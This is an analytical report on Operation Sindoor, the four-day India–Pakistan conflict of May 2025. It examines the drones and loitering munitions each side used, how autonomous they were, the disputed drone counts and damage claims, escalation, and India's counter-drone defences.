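# Pakistan's drones, Operation Sindoor and India's debate on military AI

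## The four-day conflict, the drones each side had, and why they entered India's AI debate

Operation Sindoor was India's military action against Pakistan from 7 to 10 May 2025. Pakistan calls its response Bunyanum Marsoos. The conflict was the first between the two countries in which both attacked with drones. Until then, drones had crossed the frontier only sporadically, for purposes such as smuggling. Indian officers, officials and analysts have since drawn on the conflict in a wider debate about military AI: how to defend against large numbers of drones, how much of an attack a machine should carry out without a human decision, and how fast India should buy the equipment.

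On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. India held Pakistan responsible and on 7 May struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Within hours, Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft. Over the next two nights, India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars with drones. India said Pakistan also sent waves of drones across the border, but Pakistan denied this. On the night of 9–10 May, India hit Pakistani air bases with cruise missiles and Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles, before a ceasefire on 10 May. The political scientist Christopher Clary reconstructed this sequence in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). He estimates that fewer than 200 people died and found no evidence that either side's piloted aircraft entered the other's airspace.

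### Kinds of unmanned weapon

A drone is any aircraft without a pilot on board, so the term covers very different machines. A reconnaissance drone carries cameras or other sensors, transmits what they record, and returns to base. *Pakistan's Drone Ecosystem* (Madhavan, 2025), a database from the Indian think tank Takshashila, sorts these drones by altitude, which affects what their sensors can detect and how exposed the aircraft are, and by endurance, which affects how far they can fly. A large armed drone is a similar aircraft that carries bombs or missiles, releases them, and returns to base. Most of Pakistan's large armed drones are classed as medium-altitude, long-endurance.

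*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) defines a loitering munition as an expendable uncrewed aircraft that can use sensors to hover over, detect and explode into a target. Unlike an ordinary missile, which usually has its target before launch, it can acquire a target after takeoff. This raises the question of who or what chooses the target.

FPV ("first-person view") drones are smaller and much cheaper. A pilot steers one through its onboard camera until impact, and it often carries an explosive charge. Their reputation comes from Ukraine, but *UAVs* (2026), a dossier from the London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), records complaints from pilots there about low hit rates, small explosive effect, bad weather and jamming. Many said that accurate artillery, where they had it, would be faster and cheaper. Lt Gen D.S. Hooda, a retired head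 of India's northern army command, also cited Ukraine when he called for cheap drones in great numbers in The Tribune's *The real drone war is yet to come*. He wrote that India's own strikes in May relied mainly on specialised and expensive types.

A decoy drone can be unarmed, because it only has to look enough like a threat on radar to make the defender react. Searchers in Pakistan recovered debris consistent with the Banshee, a British target drone that India probably used this way. Decoys work well alongside weapons that home in on radar, because a crew that switches on its radar to track a decoy also emits the signal those weapons follow.

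### Harpy, Harop and SkyStriker

In this debate, autonomy means the degree to which a weapon finds, selects and attacks a target without a person's decision. A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve an attack before it happens. Three Israeli designs in Indian service vary widely in autonomy, though their makers call all of them "autonomous".

The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) began developing in the 1980s, attacks radars. The launching crew sets an area in advance, up to about 200 kilometres away, and the aircraft flies there by itself and circles for as long as nine hours. Its receiver searches for preset radio frequencies, and when it detects one, the Harpy dives on the source without further approval. If the radar goes off the air, the Harpy breaks off the dive and resumes circling. Watts and Bode compiled this description from manufacturers' material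 and press reports in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023). It agrees with IAI's sales brochure, *HARPY* (2025), which describes the weapon as "fully autonomous and independent".

People therefore decide when to launch a Harpy, where it will search and what sort of signal it will look for. Which radar it hits depends on the machine and the enemy's crew. The crew can save its radar by switching it off, but a missile battery is of little use with its radar off, so the attacker has still partly succeeded. Such missions aim to suppress air defences by attacking radars and missile batteries, which makes later air strikes safer.

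Many specialists treat the Harpy as a working example of an autonomous weapon. Bode and Watts add that it remains unclear whether any armed force has fielded it in its autonomous mode, a qualification that Indian commentary tends to omit. IAI also developed a datalink that lets an operator designate the target remotely, so the answer may differ between versions.

The Harop comes from the same company and uses similar launch canisters, but it finds its targets with daylight and infrared cameras, so it can attack things that emit no signal, such as command posts, supply depots and tanks. It flies on its own to a holding area. An operator then chooses a Harop, sends it towards the target, watches the video, picks out the object to hit and orders the attack. The munition tracks the object and dives, though the operator can call off the attack. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) lists both "autonomous platform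 operation" and "man-in-the-loop attack" among the weapon's features, because the aircraft flies itself but a person authorises the strike.

Press descriptions in May 2025 were often unclear about whether a person chose the Harop's targets. *India's 'Israeli drone' gamble* (2025), published in the leading Pakistani newspaper Dawn the day after the first Harop strikes, described the weapon as autonomously seeking out radar emitters and able to operate either fully autonomously or with a human in the loop. Watts and Bode found similar statements among analysts, although the only sensors they list for the Harop are cameras. By IAI's account, a person looking at a screen chose what each Harop hit, whereas Dawn's description allows for the possibility that no one did.

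The SkyStriker, made by Elbit Systems, is a smaller weapon for troops nearer the front. Elbit's Indian partner, Alpha Design Technologies, manufactured it for an Indian Army order placed in 2021. It can stay over a target area for up to two hours with a 5-kilogram warhead, or up to one hour with a 10-kilogram warhead. Elbit Systems' *SkyStriker* (2025) uses the phrase "fully autonomous" but states in the same sentence that the weapon strikes "operator-designated targets". The SkyStriker navigates by itself while it cruises and circles. The operator designates a target, which an Elbit official in 2017 likened to dragging an icon across a screen, and the weapon then uses an optical lock to steer toward it in a dive of up to 300 knots. Elbit said in 2018 that an operator could abort as late as two seconds before impact. Elbit Systems' *Flies Like a UAS, Strikes Like a Missile* gives the sudden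 appearance of civilians as a reason to abort. The munition then goes back to circling, and a parachute allows the user to recover it.

| Weapon | What the machine does alone | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Flies to the area, searches for radar signals, selects one and attacks it | Launch, search area, type of signal |
| Harop | Flies to the holding area; tracks and dives on the chosen target | The individual target, the order to attack, any abort |
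| SkyStriker | Navigates and circles; holds an optical lock during the dive | The individual target, any abort |

None of this requires AI as the term is now usually used. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions in 2023 and found references to AI technologies for only two, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. The Harpy, which leaves the least to the operator, relies on comparing a radio signal with a preset list. Autonomy and AI are separate properties of a weapon, so a claim that India used autonomous drones in May 2025 is not by itself evidence that those drones used AI.

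The descriptions of these weapons also call for caution because they rest largely on marketing, and manufacturers have reasons to stress a weapon's autonomy to one customer and human control to another. Watts and Bode warn that they did not observe these weapons in tests and do not know the rules under which armed forces operate them. A brochure shows what a weapon can do but is poor evidence of how an Indian crew had set it up on 8 May.

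There is much less doubt that India used weapons of this family. Clary, writing for the Stimson Center, cites debris from several places in Pakistan that is consistent with the Harpy and Harop. *The Drone Frontier* (2026), from the Indian joint-warfare think tank CENJOWS, lists the Harop, the SkyStriker, the Polish Warmate and the Indian-made Nagastra-1 among the types with confirmed combat use.

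### What Pakistan owned and what it is reported to have used

Pakistan entered the conflict with a varied fleet of drones, most of them imported. An October 2024 article in South Asian Voices, an online magazine on the region's security, listed the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 and Akinci, the Chinese Wing Loong II and CH-4, and the Pakistani-made Burraq and Shahpar. All six are large aircraft used for reconnaissance, strikes or both. According to the article, Pakistan's own drone industry was weak, and dependence on foreign suppliers could hurt the country in a long war.

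Pakistan's army and air force had bought their drones separately. According to Bhai and Mitzer (2022), who track military equipment from public images and documents, the army added Chinese CH-4Bs to its Burraqs after the air force had already chosen a different Chinese model, the Wing Loong I. The Shahpar began as a reconnaissance aircraft, and an armed version of its successor can carry two munitions. Observers disagree about whether Pakistan's approach to procurement is a strength. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Strategic Use of Drones in Pakistan–India Irregular Warfare* credits Pakistan with flexible procurement and a talent for reusing commercial systems. *Pakistan Market Intelligence*, from Quwa, a publication that specialises in Pakistan's defence industry, describes overlapping projects run by rival organisations, whose poor coordination holds back large-scale production. Quwa's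 objection is more serious for a force that might want to send thousands of cheap drones, because adapting a commercial drone is much easier than producing large numbers of them.

Pakistan also had smaller Turkish drones. The Songar, a rotary-wing drone with a range of about 10 kilometres, can carry a gun or a grenade launcher. The Yiha-III is a loitering munition that Hooda, in The Tribune, ranks as low-end.

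The mix of drones Pakistan reportedly used in May 2025 looks quite different from its inventory. The Indian government said on 9 May that the Songar had taken part and mentioned one other armed drone without identifying it. Hooda, relying on media reports, wrote that most of the drones Pakistan sent were unarmed, with a few Songars and Yiha-IIIs among them. *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (Peri, 2025), written for the research centre Carnegie India, likewise describes mostly small drones. It says they were meant to locate India's air defences and to saturate them by sending so many cheap aircraft that the defenders would run short of attention, time or ammunition.

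Sources disagree on whether Pakistan flew its large armed drones against India. Madhavan lists four of them as reportedly used but acknowledges that the details are unclear. NatStrat, an Indian security think tank, found no evidence that the CH-4 or the Shahpar was used, but its *Drone Warfare Yesterday, Today and Tomorrow* (2026) includes the Burraq among the drones Pakistan sent.

| Type | Origin | Number listed (year of order) | Reports of use in May 2025 |
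|---|---|---|---|
| CH-4 | China | 10 (2019) | Madhavan: reportedly used; NatStrat: no evidence |
| Wing Loong II | China | 48 (2018) | Madhavan: reportedly used |
| Bayraktar TB2 | Türkiye | 9 (2021) | Madhavan: reportedly used |
| Bayraktar Akinci | Türkiye | 1 (2022) | Madhavan: reportedly used |
| Songar | Türkiye | No reliable figure | Named by the Indian government |
| Yiha-III | Türkiye | No figure | Media reports, cited in The Tribune |
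| Burraq | Pakistan | No figure | NatStrat: used |
| Shahpar | Pakistan | No figure | NatStrat: no evidence |

The numbers come from Madhavan, and an entry with an order date does not show how many aircraft were ready to fly in May 2025. Her figure of 300 to 400 for the Songar is best left out, because it matches the Indian estimate of all the drones Pakistan launched on one night and she gives no order date for it. The safest reading is that Pakistan owned Chinese armed drones, that nobody has shown it used them against India, and that most of the drones that crossed the border were small and cheap.

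### Pakistan as a sample of Chinese capability

China is the larger rival in Indian military planning, and a clash with Chinese troops at Galwan in June 2020 set off India's first rush for drones. CENJOWS traces the emergency lease of Israeli Heron TPs and the faster evaluation of the American MQ-9B to that clash. In October 2024, India agreed to buy 31 MQ-9Bs for about $4 billion. Because the debate grew out of a clash with China, four days of fighting with Pakistan would ordinarily be marginal to it.

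Indian officers have argued that Pakistan did not fight alone. Lt Gen Rahul Singh, the deputy chief of army staff, said that Pakistan was the immediate adversary but had the backing of China and Türkiye. Peri cites his statement to support the view that India must factor China into any future crisis with Pakistan. Lt Gen Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the operation, told reporters that "there was both overt and covert support from China to Pakistan" and that he expected it to continue. According to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*, Sahni also described the army's use of AI to locate targets, with a human in the loop, at the same briefing.

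If the officers are right, Pakistan's equipment gives India a rare look at Chinese weapons in use. China's overt support is easy to accept because it supplies most of Pakistan's military imports, but the claim of covert support comes only from officers on one side of the conflict. Peri points out that Pakistan is also likely to share what it learned about Indian defences with China.

The conflict may reveal little about Chinese drones. The Chinese systems that drew most notice in May 2025 were the J-10 fighter, the PL-15 air-to-air missile and the HQ-9 air-defence system, the three that Clary singles out for the Stimson Center. The small drones that Indian accounts identify by name were Turkish. *When Drones Dare to Dump Hellfire*, an opinion column in The Quint, described the whole incoming force as "Turkish and Chinese". NatStrat suggested that the conflict gave India grounds to doubt the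 effectiveness of both countries' drones, but the same article found no evidence of the Chinese CH-3 or CH-4 in action. If they did not fly, the conflict cannot show how well they work. Pakistan also fielded nothing like the Jiu Tian, a Chinese carrier aircraft that NatStrat describes as able to release up to 100 small drones in flight. India's success is evidence of how well it can defend against cheap, mostly unarmed drones arriving in large numbers. A Chinese attack could include those along with much else that India has not yet had to face.

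## What outside reconstructions show about the drone exchanges

Two studies by authors from outside India and Pakistan reconstruct the exchanges night by night. The Stimson Center published Clary's paper on 28 May 2025, eighteen days after the ceasefire. He worked from official briefings, press reports, videos of air-defence fire, social media photographs of debris, and satellite images, and he expects others to rewrite his account as more information comes out.

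Clary infers that damage was probably small if no satellite image or leak turns up, because large warheads leave marks that commercial satellites can photograph and governments have trouble hiding widespread destruction. This test works well for missiles, but drones carry such small warheads that a direct hit on a radar may leave nothing visible from orbit. He therefore finds both sides' claims of drone damage hard to validate.

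Military historian Adrien Fontanellaz wrote the other study for the Centre d'Histoire et de Prospective Militaires (CHPM), a Swiss think tank. It was published in January 2026, and ThePrint's *IAF achieved air superiority in Op Sindoor, forced Pakistan to seek ceasefire* quotes it at length. Fontanellaz confirmed aircraft losses from pictures of wreckage. He was wary of the two air forces' own tallies because an aircraft that vanishes from radar may only have turned sharply behind a mountain. He concludes that India suffered a serious setback on 7 May but had won air superiority over much of Pakistan by the morning of 10 May, meaning it could strike there at will while its missiles lasted.

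Some reports gave the study more official weight than it has. India TV's *India's air superiority coerced Pakistan into a ceasefire during Operation Sindoor* (2026) credited it to a retired Swiss Air Force officer, probably confusing Fontanellaz with Claude Meier, the retired major general who chairs CHPM and sat on the review committee. Pakistani analysts dispute the study's neutrality. Bilal's *Analysing the Misreading of Operational Outcomes* (2026) objects that Fontanellaz declares a winner after conceding that accurate damage assessment is extremely difficult. Bilal also notes that the translator, a former French officer, had professional links to the Rafale, the French fighter that India flies. The translator's career is weak evidence of bias in a text that someone else wrote. The objection about damage assessment is stronger, especially where the Indian Air Force is the only source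 for a claim.

Fontanellaz has since moved closer to the Indian side. In May 2026, he published a joint paper with the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (CAPSS), an Indian think tank, to mark the operation's first anniversary. *When Strategy Met Geopolitics* (Naik and Fontanellaz 2026) treats the operation as a clear Indian success. That does not discredit the earlier study, but it is a reason to check its claims against Clary's where the two overlap.

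### The night of 7–8 May and the Indian reply

By India's account, the first Pakistani drones arrived at about 8.30 pm on 7 May. In the Press Information Bureau's *Pakistan's Bid to Escalate Negated* (2025), the Indian defence ministry named 15 places that it said Pakistan had tried to hit with drones and missiles, from Srinagar in the north to Bhuj near the Arabian Sea. It said Indian defences had neutralised the attacks.

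Fontanellaz puts the number of drones above 300. He believes Pakistan planned to use cheap decoys to make Indian crews switch on their radars, which Pakistani listening equipment could then locate. Songars and Yiha-IIIs, flying among or behind the decoys, would attack whatever was exposed. He thinks the plan failed because Indian crews kept most radars off and switched on the rest only briefly.

Pakistan's military spokesmen denied the attack until the last night of the conflict. Clary still treats it as real because videos and eyewitness accounts show Indian guns and missiles firing on both nights. But he found no pictures of drone debris in India from the mornings of 8 or 9 May, and wreckage of the Yiha-III did not appear on social media until 10 May. Indian crews were clearly shooting at something, but claims about the number and types of drones they faced that night depend much more on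 India's word.

India replied on the morning of 8 May by sending Harpy and Harop loitering munitions against Pakistani air-defence radars and batteries. Its defence ministry claimed one specific result, that an air-defence system at Lahore had been "neutralised". Pakistan's count of drones shot down rose during the day from 12 to 25 in Dawn's *25 Israeli-made drones used by India in attempt to attack Pakistan* (2025), and reached 29 in The Express Tribune's *Pakistan downs 29 Israeli-made Harop drones used by India* (2025).

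The chief military spokesman, Lt Gen Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, also acknowledged that one more drone had got through near Lahore, wounding four soldiers and partly damaging a piece of equipment he did not identify. He added that the drones had killed a civilian in Sindh. Michigan Public's *India and Pakistan trade attacks amid risk of war between nuclear states* (2025) reported that Lahore residents heard blasts near an old airport that morning. The Lahore strike is the best-supported drone hit of the conflict because Pakistan itself confirmed it. India and Pakistan disagree about what the drone hit and how much damage it did.

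### The night of 8–9 May

India gave its best-known figure at a briefing the next day. According to the Embassy of India in Rabat's *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION SINDOOR* (2025), some 300 to 400 drones tried to cross at 36 places between Leh, in the far north, and Sir Creek, on the coast. Indian forces brought down "a number of these", and the officers thought Pakistan was probably trying to test air defences and gather intelligence. They also reported that India had sent armed drones at four Pakistani air-defence sites and destroyed one radar.

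Pakistan claimed to have brought down another 48 Indian drones between that evening and midday on 9 May, which, added to the earlier 29, made a total of 77. These figures cannot establish how the drones came down. A loitering munition ends as wreckage whether gunners hit it, jamming crashes it or it dives into its target, so debris is much better evidence of a launch than of an interception. Clary also found less contemporary evidence for this second Indian round than for the first.

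Arab News' *Pakistan says India sending drones to detect location of weapons system* (2025) quotes Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, explaining to parliament why so many drones had flown so far into the country. He said crews had let them come in to avoid giving away their own positions, and had shot them down once they descended. Fontanellaz describes similar behaviour as a loss, because Pakistan could see less of its own airspace when several undamaged radars stopped transmitting, but it could also have been a tactic, as Asif presented it.

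The evidence that Indian drones destroyed radars is weaker than it first appears. Fontanellaz counts eight air-defence sites struck on 8 May and four on 9 May, and says that images document the loss of at least two early-warning radars, at Chunian and Pasrur. But the Embassy of India in Hanoi's *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION SINDOOR* (2025) lists both places among the targets of 10 May, when fighter aircraft hit Chunian with air-launched weapons and precision munitions hit the radar site at Pasrur. India published satellite images of both sites after the fighting, but Clary knew of no commercial imagery that confirmed either strike. India may have hit each site twice, but a picture of a wrecked radar does not show which weapon destroyed it, so these two losses cannot safely be credited to the Harpy or Harop.

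The studies also differ about Pakistan's weapons that night. Fontanellaz writes that large Turkish TB2 and Akinci drones released guided munitions from higher altitude, and that Pakistan also fired salvos of Fatah rockets and Hatf-II ballistic missiles. Clary thinks it plausible that Pakistan fired no short-range ballistic missiles before sunset on 9 May, and the largest Pakistani drone he could identify from debris in India was the Yiha-III. The lack of wreckage leaves the claim about the TB2 and Akinci without physical support but does not rule it out, since those drones could have attacked and flown home.

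### The night of 9–10 May

According to Fontanellaz, the third Pakistani wave lasted from 8 p.m. to 1.30 a.m. and concentrated on air stations and nearby batteries of the S-400, India's Russian-made long-range air-defence system. Indian officers reported intrusions at more than 26 places. At a briefing, they admitted limited damage to equipment and personnel at four air stations, Udhampur, Pathankot, Adampur and Bhuj, and in the Hindi part they also named Bathinda.

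Pakistan now acknowledged attacking and claimed major damage at 15 air bases. The only possible visual evidence Clary found for this was an ambiguous satellite image of one building at Udhampur. India's claim of minimal damage is therefore fairly credible, though less certain for drones than for missiles. The Yiha-III's warhead is probably a tenth the size of a cruise missile's, or smaller, so its damage would be harder to see in images.

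India's own strikes that morning came in two rounds. Between 2 and 5 a.m., Indian aircraft fired BrahMos, SCALP-EG and Rampage missiles from inside Indian airspace at seven sites, five of them air bases. Fontanellaz writes that this round mostly targeted Pakistan's drones and their support facilities, and that a second round at 10 a.m. widened the targets to include piloted aircraft. Commercial satellite images confirm damage at most of the air bases India named.

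### Why the counts of Pakistani drones differ

The figures cover different periods and measure different things. Layton (2025), in a paper for the Australian air force's Air and Space Power Centre, reports India's assessment that about 600 drones were engaged over the whole conflict.

| Figure | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 300 | Night of 7–8 May | Drones launched | CHPM study, in ThePrint |
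| 300–400 | Night of 8–9 May | Drones that tried to cross | Indian briefing of 9 May |
| About 600 | Night of 8–9 May | Drones launched | CHPM study, in ThePrint |
| About 600 | Whole conflict | Drones that India engaged | Layton |

The two Indian figures are compatible, since 300 to 400 drones on one night would leave about 200 to 300 for the other nights. The CHPM figures are much harder to reconcile with them. Fontanellaz calls the third wave larger than the second, and if he means it had more drones, his three waves total over 1,500. Many of those could have crashed or turned back before anyone fired at them. But he also writes that anti-aircraft guns destroyed more than half of Pakistan's drones. That would be over 750 destroyed by guns alone, while India says it engaged about 600 by any means.

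A total for the whole conflict may have been mistaken for the figure for a single night. Layton makes a similar mistake when he pairs the 300 to 400 drones with 26 locations, the number India gave for the following night. Drones are also hard to count because one drone can produce several radar tracks and two batteries can claim the same kill. Pakistan sent hundreds of drones, but no published total is reliable enough to give a more exact number.

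### A Pakistani account against the physical evidence

Ahmad (2026), a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies in Islamabad, argues that India turned to drones because it had lost the air battle of 7 May. He counts 78 Indian drones in the first two days, including Harops and Polish Warmates. He writes that Pakistani crews set out decoy radars and held their fire until the drones had little endurance left, then shot them down below 3,000 feet. He says that no Indian drone reached its target on 10 May, while Pakistan's drones carried out precision strikes on Indian airfields and logistics hubs.

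Other Pakistani statements support parts of this account. Asif described the same waiting tactic during the fighting, and the figure of 78 is consistent with other Pakistani figures. In The News' *Dar says Pakistan has to become economic power following victory over India* (2025), the deputy prime minister, Ishaq Dar, spoke of 80 Indian drones in 36 hours. He said one hit a military installation and injured one person, whereas the army had reported four wounded. Oneindia presented these remarks as an admission that drones had struck Nur Khan, an air base near Islamabad, but in the remarks it quotes, Dar mentions the 80 drones and the attack on Nur Khan separately.

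Nobody can check Ahmad's claim about 10 May from satellite pictures, because India used drones and missiles together that morning and a picture of a cratered runway can't show whether a small munition missed. But his account omits the missile damage, including craters in the runways at Sargodha and Rahim Yar Khan and hits on hangars at Sukkur, Bholari and Jacobabad. There is little evidence for the Pakistani "precision strikes" beyond India's admission of limited damage at a few air stations. Pakistani drones may well have hit something there, but no such evidence supports the claimed strikes on logistics hubs.

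### Drones and the missile strikes of 10 May

The reconstructions suggest that missiles mattered more to the conflict than drones, despite the number of drones used. Fontanellaz reports that India used roughly 50 long-range munitions in its strikes on 10 May, and he attributes nearly all the serious damage of the final day to them. The accompanying list of Pakistani losses, which includes four or five F-16 fighters on the ground, is the Indian Air Force's own estimate. Clary saw no clear evidence that the strikes had hit any aircraft, and he quotes the arms-control specialist Jeffrey Lewis, who judged that the damage would not disable the bases. Pakistan later acknowledged light damage to a radar aircraft at Bholari and the deaths of five personnel there. Even on the lower estimates, the missiles did far more visible harm than either side's drones.

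Drones may still have helped the missiles get through. Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, writes that decoys and loitering munitions, along with good intelligence, made India's precision strikes possible. Clary writes more cautiously that the earlier drone attacks "may have weakened" Pakistan's defences by damaging equipment or making crews reluctant to use their radars.

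On 7 May, the first night of the conflict, India's missiles hit targets deep inside Pakistan even though India had not suppressed air defences first, but Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft. The drone campaign may therefore have done more to protect Indian pilots on 10 May than to clear a path for their missiles. Fontanellaz also attributes the pilots' safety to the S-400, which threatened Pakistan's radar aircraft, and to India's success in blunting Pakistan's own attacks. He similarly notes that piloted aircraft flew about 1,000 combat sorties in Azerbaijan's 2020 victory over Armenia, which many observers put down to drones.

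### Drones and escalation

Ahmad argues that the political threshold for using drones is lower than for piloted aircraft, and that drones let Pakistan respond without escalating too far. India's defence ministry reasoned similarly on 8 May, when it called its strikes a response "in the same domain with same intensity". A drone strike looks like a limited step to the side that orders it because no pilot can be killed or captured and the warheads are small.

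Because Pakistan had denied its own attack, its public saw the Indian strikes of 8 May as fresh aggression. Chaudhry called them "a serious, serious provocation". Clary adds that even Pakistanis who believed India's account might have thought the exchange unequal, because Pakistan's drones had gone to fairly small cities and India's to Karachi and Lahore, the two largest in Pakistan. The drone attacks on India continued over the next two nights. Air Marshal Bharti, India's head of air operations, said after the ceasefire that these "relentless attacks" had persuaded Indian leaders to strike "where it would hurt". Indian missiles hit Pakistan's air bases little more than two days after the first reported drones.

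The choice of targets made restraint harder to recognise, because a strike on a radar, even with a small warhead, could look like preparation for a larger attack. In Fontanellaz's account, the strikes were partly preparation. He describes the drone campaign as a second stage of escalation that India had planned beforehand and that made a further stage easier.

Drones also brought risks for civilians. Indian officers complained that Pakistan had left its civil airspace open during the first attack, and showed tracking data for an Airbus from Dammam that landed in Lahore at 9.10 p.m., forty minutes after the drones reportedly took off. Air-defence crews were then looking for small, unfamiliar objects while airliners were flying in the same airspace.

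Clary credits both governments with calibrating their actions, and both accepted a ceasefire when they could have kept fighting. But American officials were already alarmed while drones were still the main long-range weapon in use. On the evening of 9 May, Indian time, Vice President J.D. Vance called Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn of a high probability of "dramatic escalation", several hours before India's missiles hit the air bases. CNN attributed the call to new intelligence. Clary does not know what the intelligence was, but suggests that the United States may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear forces.

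## What India's forces report about counter-drone defence, AI and autonomy

Almost all public information about how India stopped the drones comes from its own serving and retired officers. They know the equipment but have reasons to praise it. In the Press Information Bureau's *Operation SINDOOR* (2025), published four days after the ceasefire, the government called its air defences "an impenetrable wall", although officers had already admitted damage at four air stations. The officers' accounts are more useful for understanding how the defence works and what shortcomings they found.

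### One drone's path through the defence

Brigadier Anshuman Narang, a retired artillery officer, examined Pakistan's Turkish drones and India's defences against them in the Centre for Joint Warfare Studies' *Operation Sindoor* (2025). He writes that most Indian radars, except calibrated low-level lightweight ones, could not easily detect the drones because such small objects reflect little of the signal.

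Once a sensor has found the drone, air-defence networks can share its track with other units. Akashteer links the army's air-defence units and connects to IACCS, the air force's network, which also links the long-range missile batteries. Saxena (2026), in *Shield and Sword*, adds that the navy's network, Trigun, connects to it too. A gun crew can therefore learn about a drone that its own radar has missed, and two batteries are less likely to fire at the same target.

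Defenders also have to work out whose drone it is. That was difficult near the Line of Control, the military frontier in Kashmir, where both armies had reconnaissance drones hovering. Retired Major General Indrabalan told the news site Onmanorama that India's ability to distinguish friend from foe "was lacking", and that Pakistan possibly had the same problem.

The choice of weapon depends largely on range. According to Narang, Indian-made counter-drone systems reach 1 to 2 kilometres, the L-70 gun 3.5, the shoulder-fired Igla-S missile 6, the Akash missile 25 to 30, and the larger Barak-8 about 70. The shortest-range equipment includes jammers, which drown out the drone's radio link or satellite navigation, and spoofers, which feed it false signals. Narang cites an estimate that jamming and spoofing stopped only about 20 drones on the night of 8–9 May, while guns and other weapons destroyed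 most of the rest.

| Step | What the equipment does | What people do | What the officers' accounts leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sensors pick up and track the drone | Crews decide when to switch on their radars | How many drones the radars missed |
| Shared picture | Akashteer and IACCS combine tracks | Staff at control centres use the picture | How far software sorts friend from foe |
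| Choice of weapon | The networks connect sensors to batteries | Unclear | Whether software recommends or assigns a weapon |
| Jamming or firing | Sights and radars help aim; jammers transmit | Crews operate the weapons | Who approves each shot, and whether any system can fire without approval |

The Press Information Bureau wrote that the Akash missile system can engage several targets in "Group Mode or Autonomous Mode". Given the contrast with group mode, "autonomous" probably means that a battery operates alone, without a headquarters controlling it alongside others. The phrase does not show that the missiles launch without a crew's approval.

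### Old guns and the cost of a shot

The army had long been waiting to replace many of the weapons that stopped small drones. Peri singles out two anti-aircraft guns, the 40 mm L-70 and the 23 mm Zu-23, which remained in service because procurement was slow. New sights, motors and airburst shells made them effective and cheap against small drones, and he calls the delay "a blessing in disguise". An airburst shell explodes near its target and scatters fragments, so it does not need a direct hit.

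The benefit came from upgrading the guns, so it is a poor argument for slow procurement in general. Peri doesn't say how many rounds were fired per drone destroyed, so readers can't calculate the guns' efficiency from his account. The guns also have a short range, so they protect only what is close to them, and Narang worries about important sites that had no such cover.

An attacker can send cheap drones partly to use up the defender's expensive missiles. Outlook India (2026) used the phrase "a $3,000 drone against a million-dollar missile" in a headline about remarks by General N.S. Raja Subramani, India's chief of defence staff. Those figures are round numbers rather than the prices of any particular Pakistani drone or Indian missile. At $3,000 per drone, a hypothetical wave of 600, the size Peri gives for one Pakistani salvo, would cost Pakistan $1.8 million. The table assumes that one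 missile, or $5,000 worth of shells, destroys each drone.

| India's response | Calculation | Cost to India | Cost per dollar Pakistan spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles only | 600 × $1 million | $600 million | $333 |
| Guns only | 600 × $5,000 | $3 million | $1.67 |
| Guns for 570, missiles for 30 | $2.85 million + $30 million | $32.85 million | $18.25 |

In the mixed case, missiles stop 5 per cent of the drones but account for 91 per cent of the cost. Halving the number of missiles would save about $15 million, compared with about $1.4 million from halving the price of shells. The defender therefore saves most by knowing which drones need a missile. Indrabalan said that crews in May used up ammunition when they could not tell decoys from armed drones.

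Such cost ratios leave out the value of what the drone might have hit. Retired Air Marshal Anil Chopra told Rana (2026), in *The future isn't manned vs unmanned*, that a commander must weigh the price of a BrahMos cruise missile against the value of its target. By the same reasoning, a million-dollar missile is worth firing if it saves a radar worth many times more. The number of missiles available can be a tighter limit than money, because an air-defence battery that has fired its missiles at drones may have none left for the aircraft that follow.

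Narang infers from the varied wreckage and the firing of medium-range missiles that Pakistan must have sent TB2s or something larger. But the missiles are uncertain evidence of the drones' size, because a crew unsure of its target could also have fired an expensive missile at a cheap drone.

### Narang's lessons and the gaps in electronic warfare

Narang mainly recommends that every sensor in the counter-drone grid have a backup of a different kind. He would back up cameras with microphones, and passive radars, which only receive signals, with active ones. He wants every layer of the defence to include at least one Indian-made weapon, so that a foreign supplier cannot disable the layer by withholding parts. For protection that does not depend on hitting drones, he recommends tunnels, covered shelters, and enough decoys to make up at least half of the apparent targets.

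Some of his proposals extend beyond the armed forces. He would teach local officials, religious organisations and border residents to detect and block drones, and would tighten the rules on drone components, which anyone can buy and assemble. After each attack, investigators would share what they learn from the wreckage with the military, police forces and Indian manufacturers. He also asks for independent teams to test Indian counter-drone equipment against China's and Pakistan's most advanced drones, and Indian drones against the kind of jamming an enemy would use.

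The testing proposal matters because Narang could not fully explain what happened in May. He reports Songars as far inside India as Amritsar, well beyond their advertised 10-kilometre range. Many flew more than 1,000 metres above the ground, far over the usual stated ceiling of 300 metres. He also thinks strong jamming should have stopped them. His possible explanations are better batteries, radios that hop between frequencies, Chinese satellite links, India's own mobile-phone network, or AI that lets a drone fly without satellite navigation.

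These explanations are guesses, and he may have misidentified some of the drones. Each explanation would also require a different remedy. A wider-band jammer might defeat frequency hopping, and a phone company could cut off service, but neither would stop a drone that needs no signal. Narang expects Pakistan to acquire FPV drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which have no radio link to jam. He says Russia has extended the range of such drones to nearly 40 kilometres.

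Narang holds a research chair named after Adani Defence, an Indian arms company, and his call for entirely Indian-made equipment would suit such a company. He also relies heavily on Chinese websites and social media. His account of what Pakistan's drones could do depends on those sources, but his proposals for backup sensors and hostile testing do not.

Indrabalan told Onmanorama that many of India's own drones operate on open civilian frequencies, which makes them easy to jam, deceive or hack, and that troops had not trained to use drones as frontline weapons. India still imports many critical drone parts, including autopilot circuit boards and navigation chips. He proposed encrypted military frequencies and a better Indian satellite-navigation system. A force that relies on civilian frequencies may also bring down its own drones when it jams those bands to stop enemy drones.

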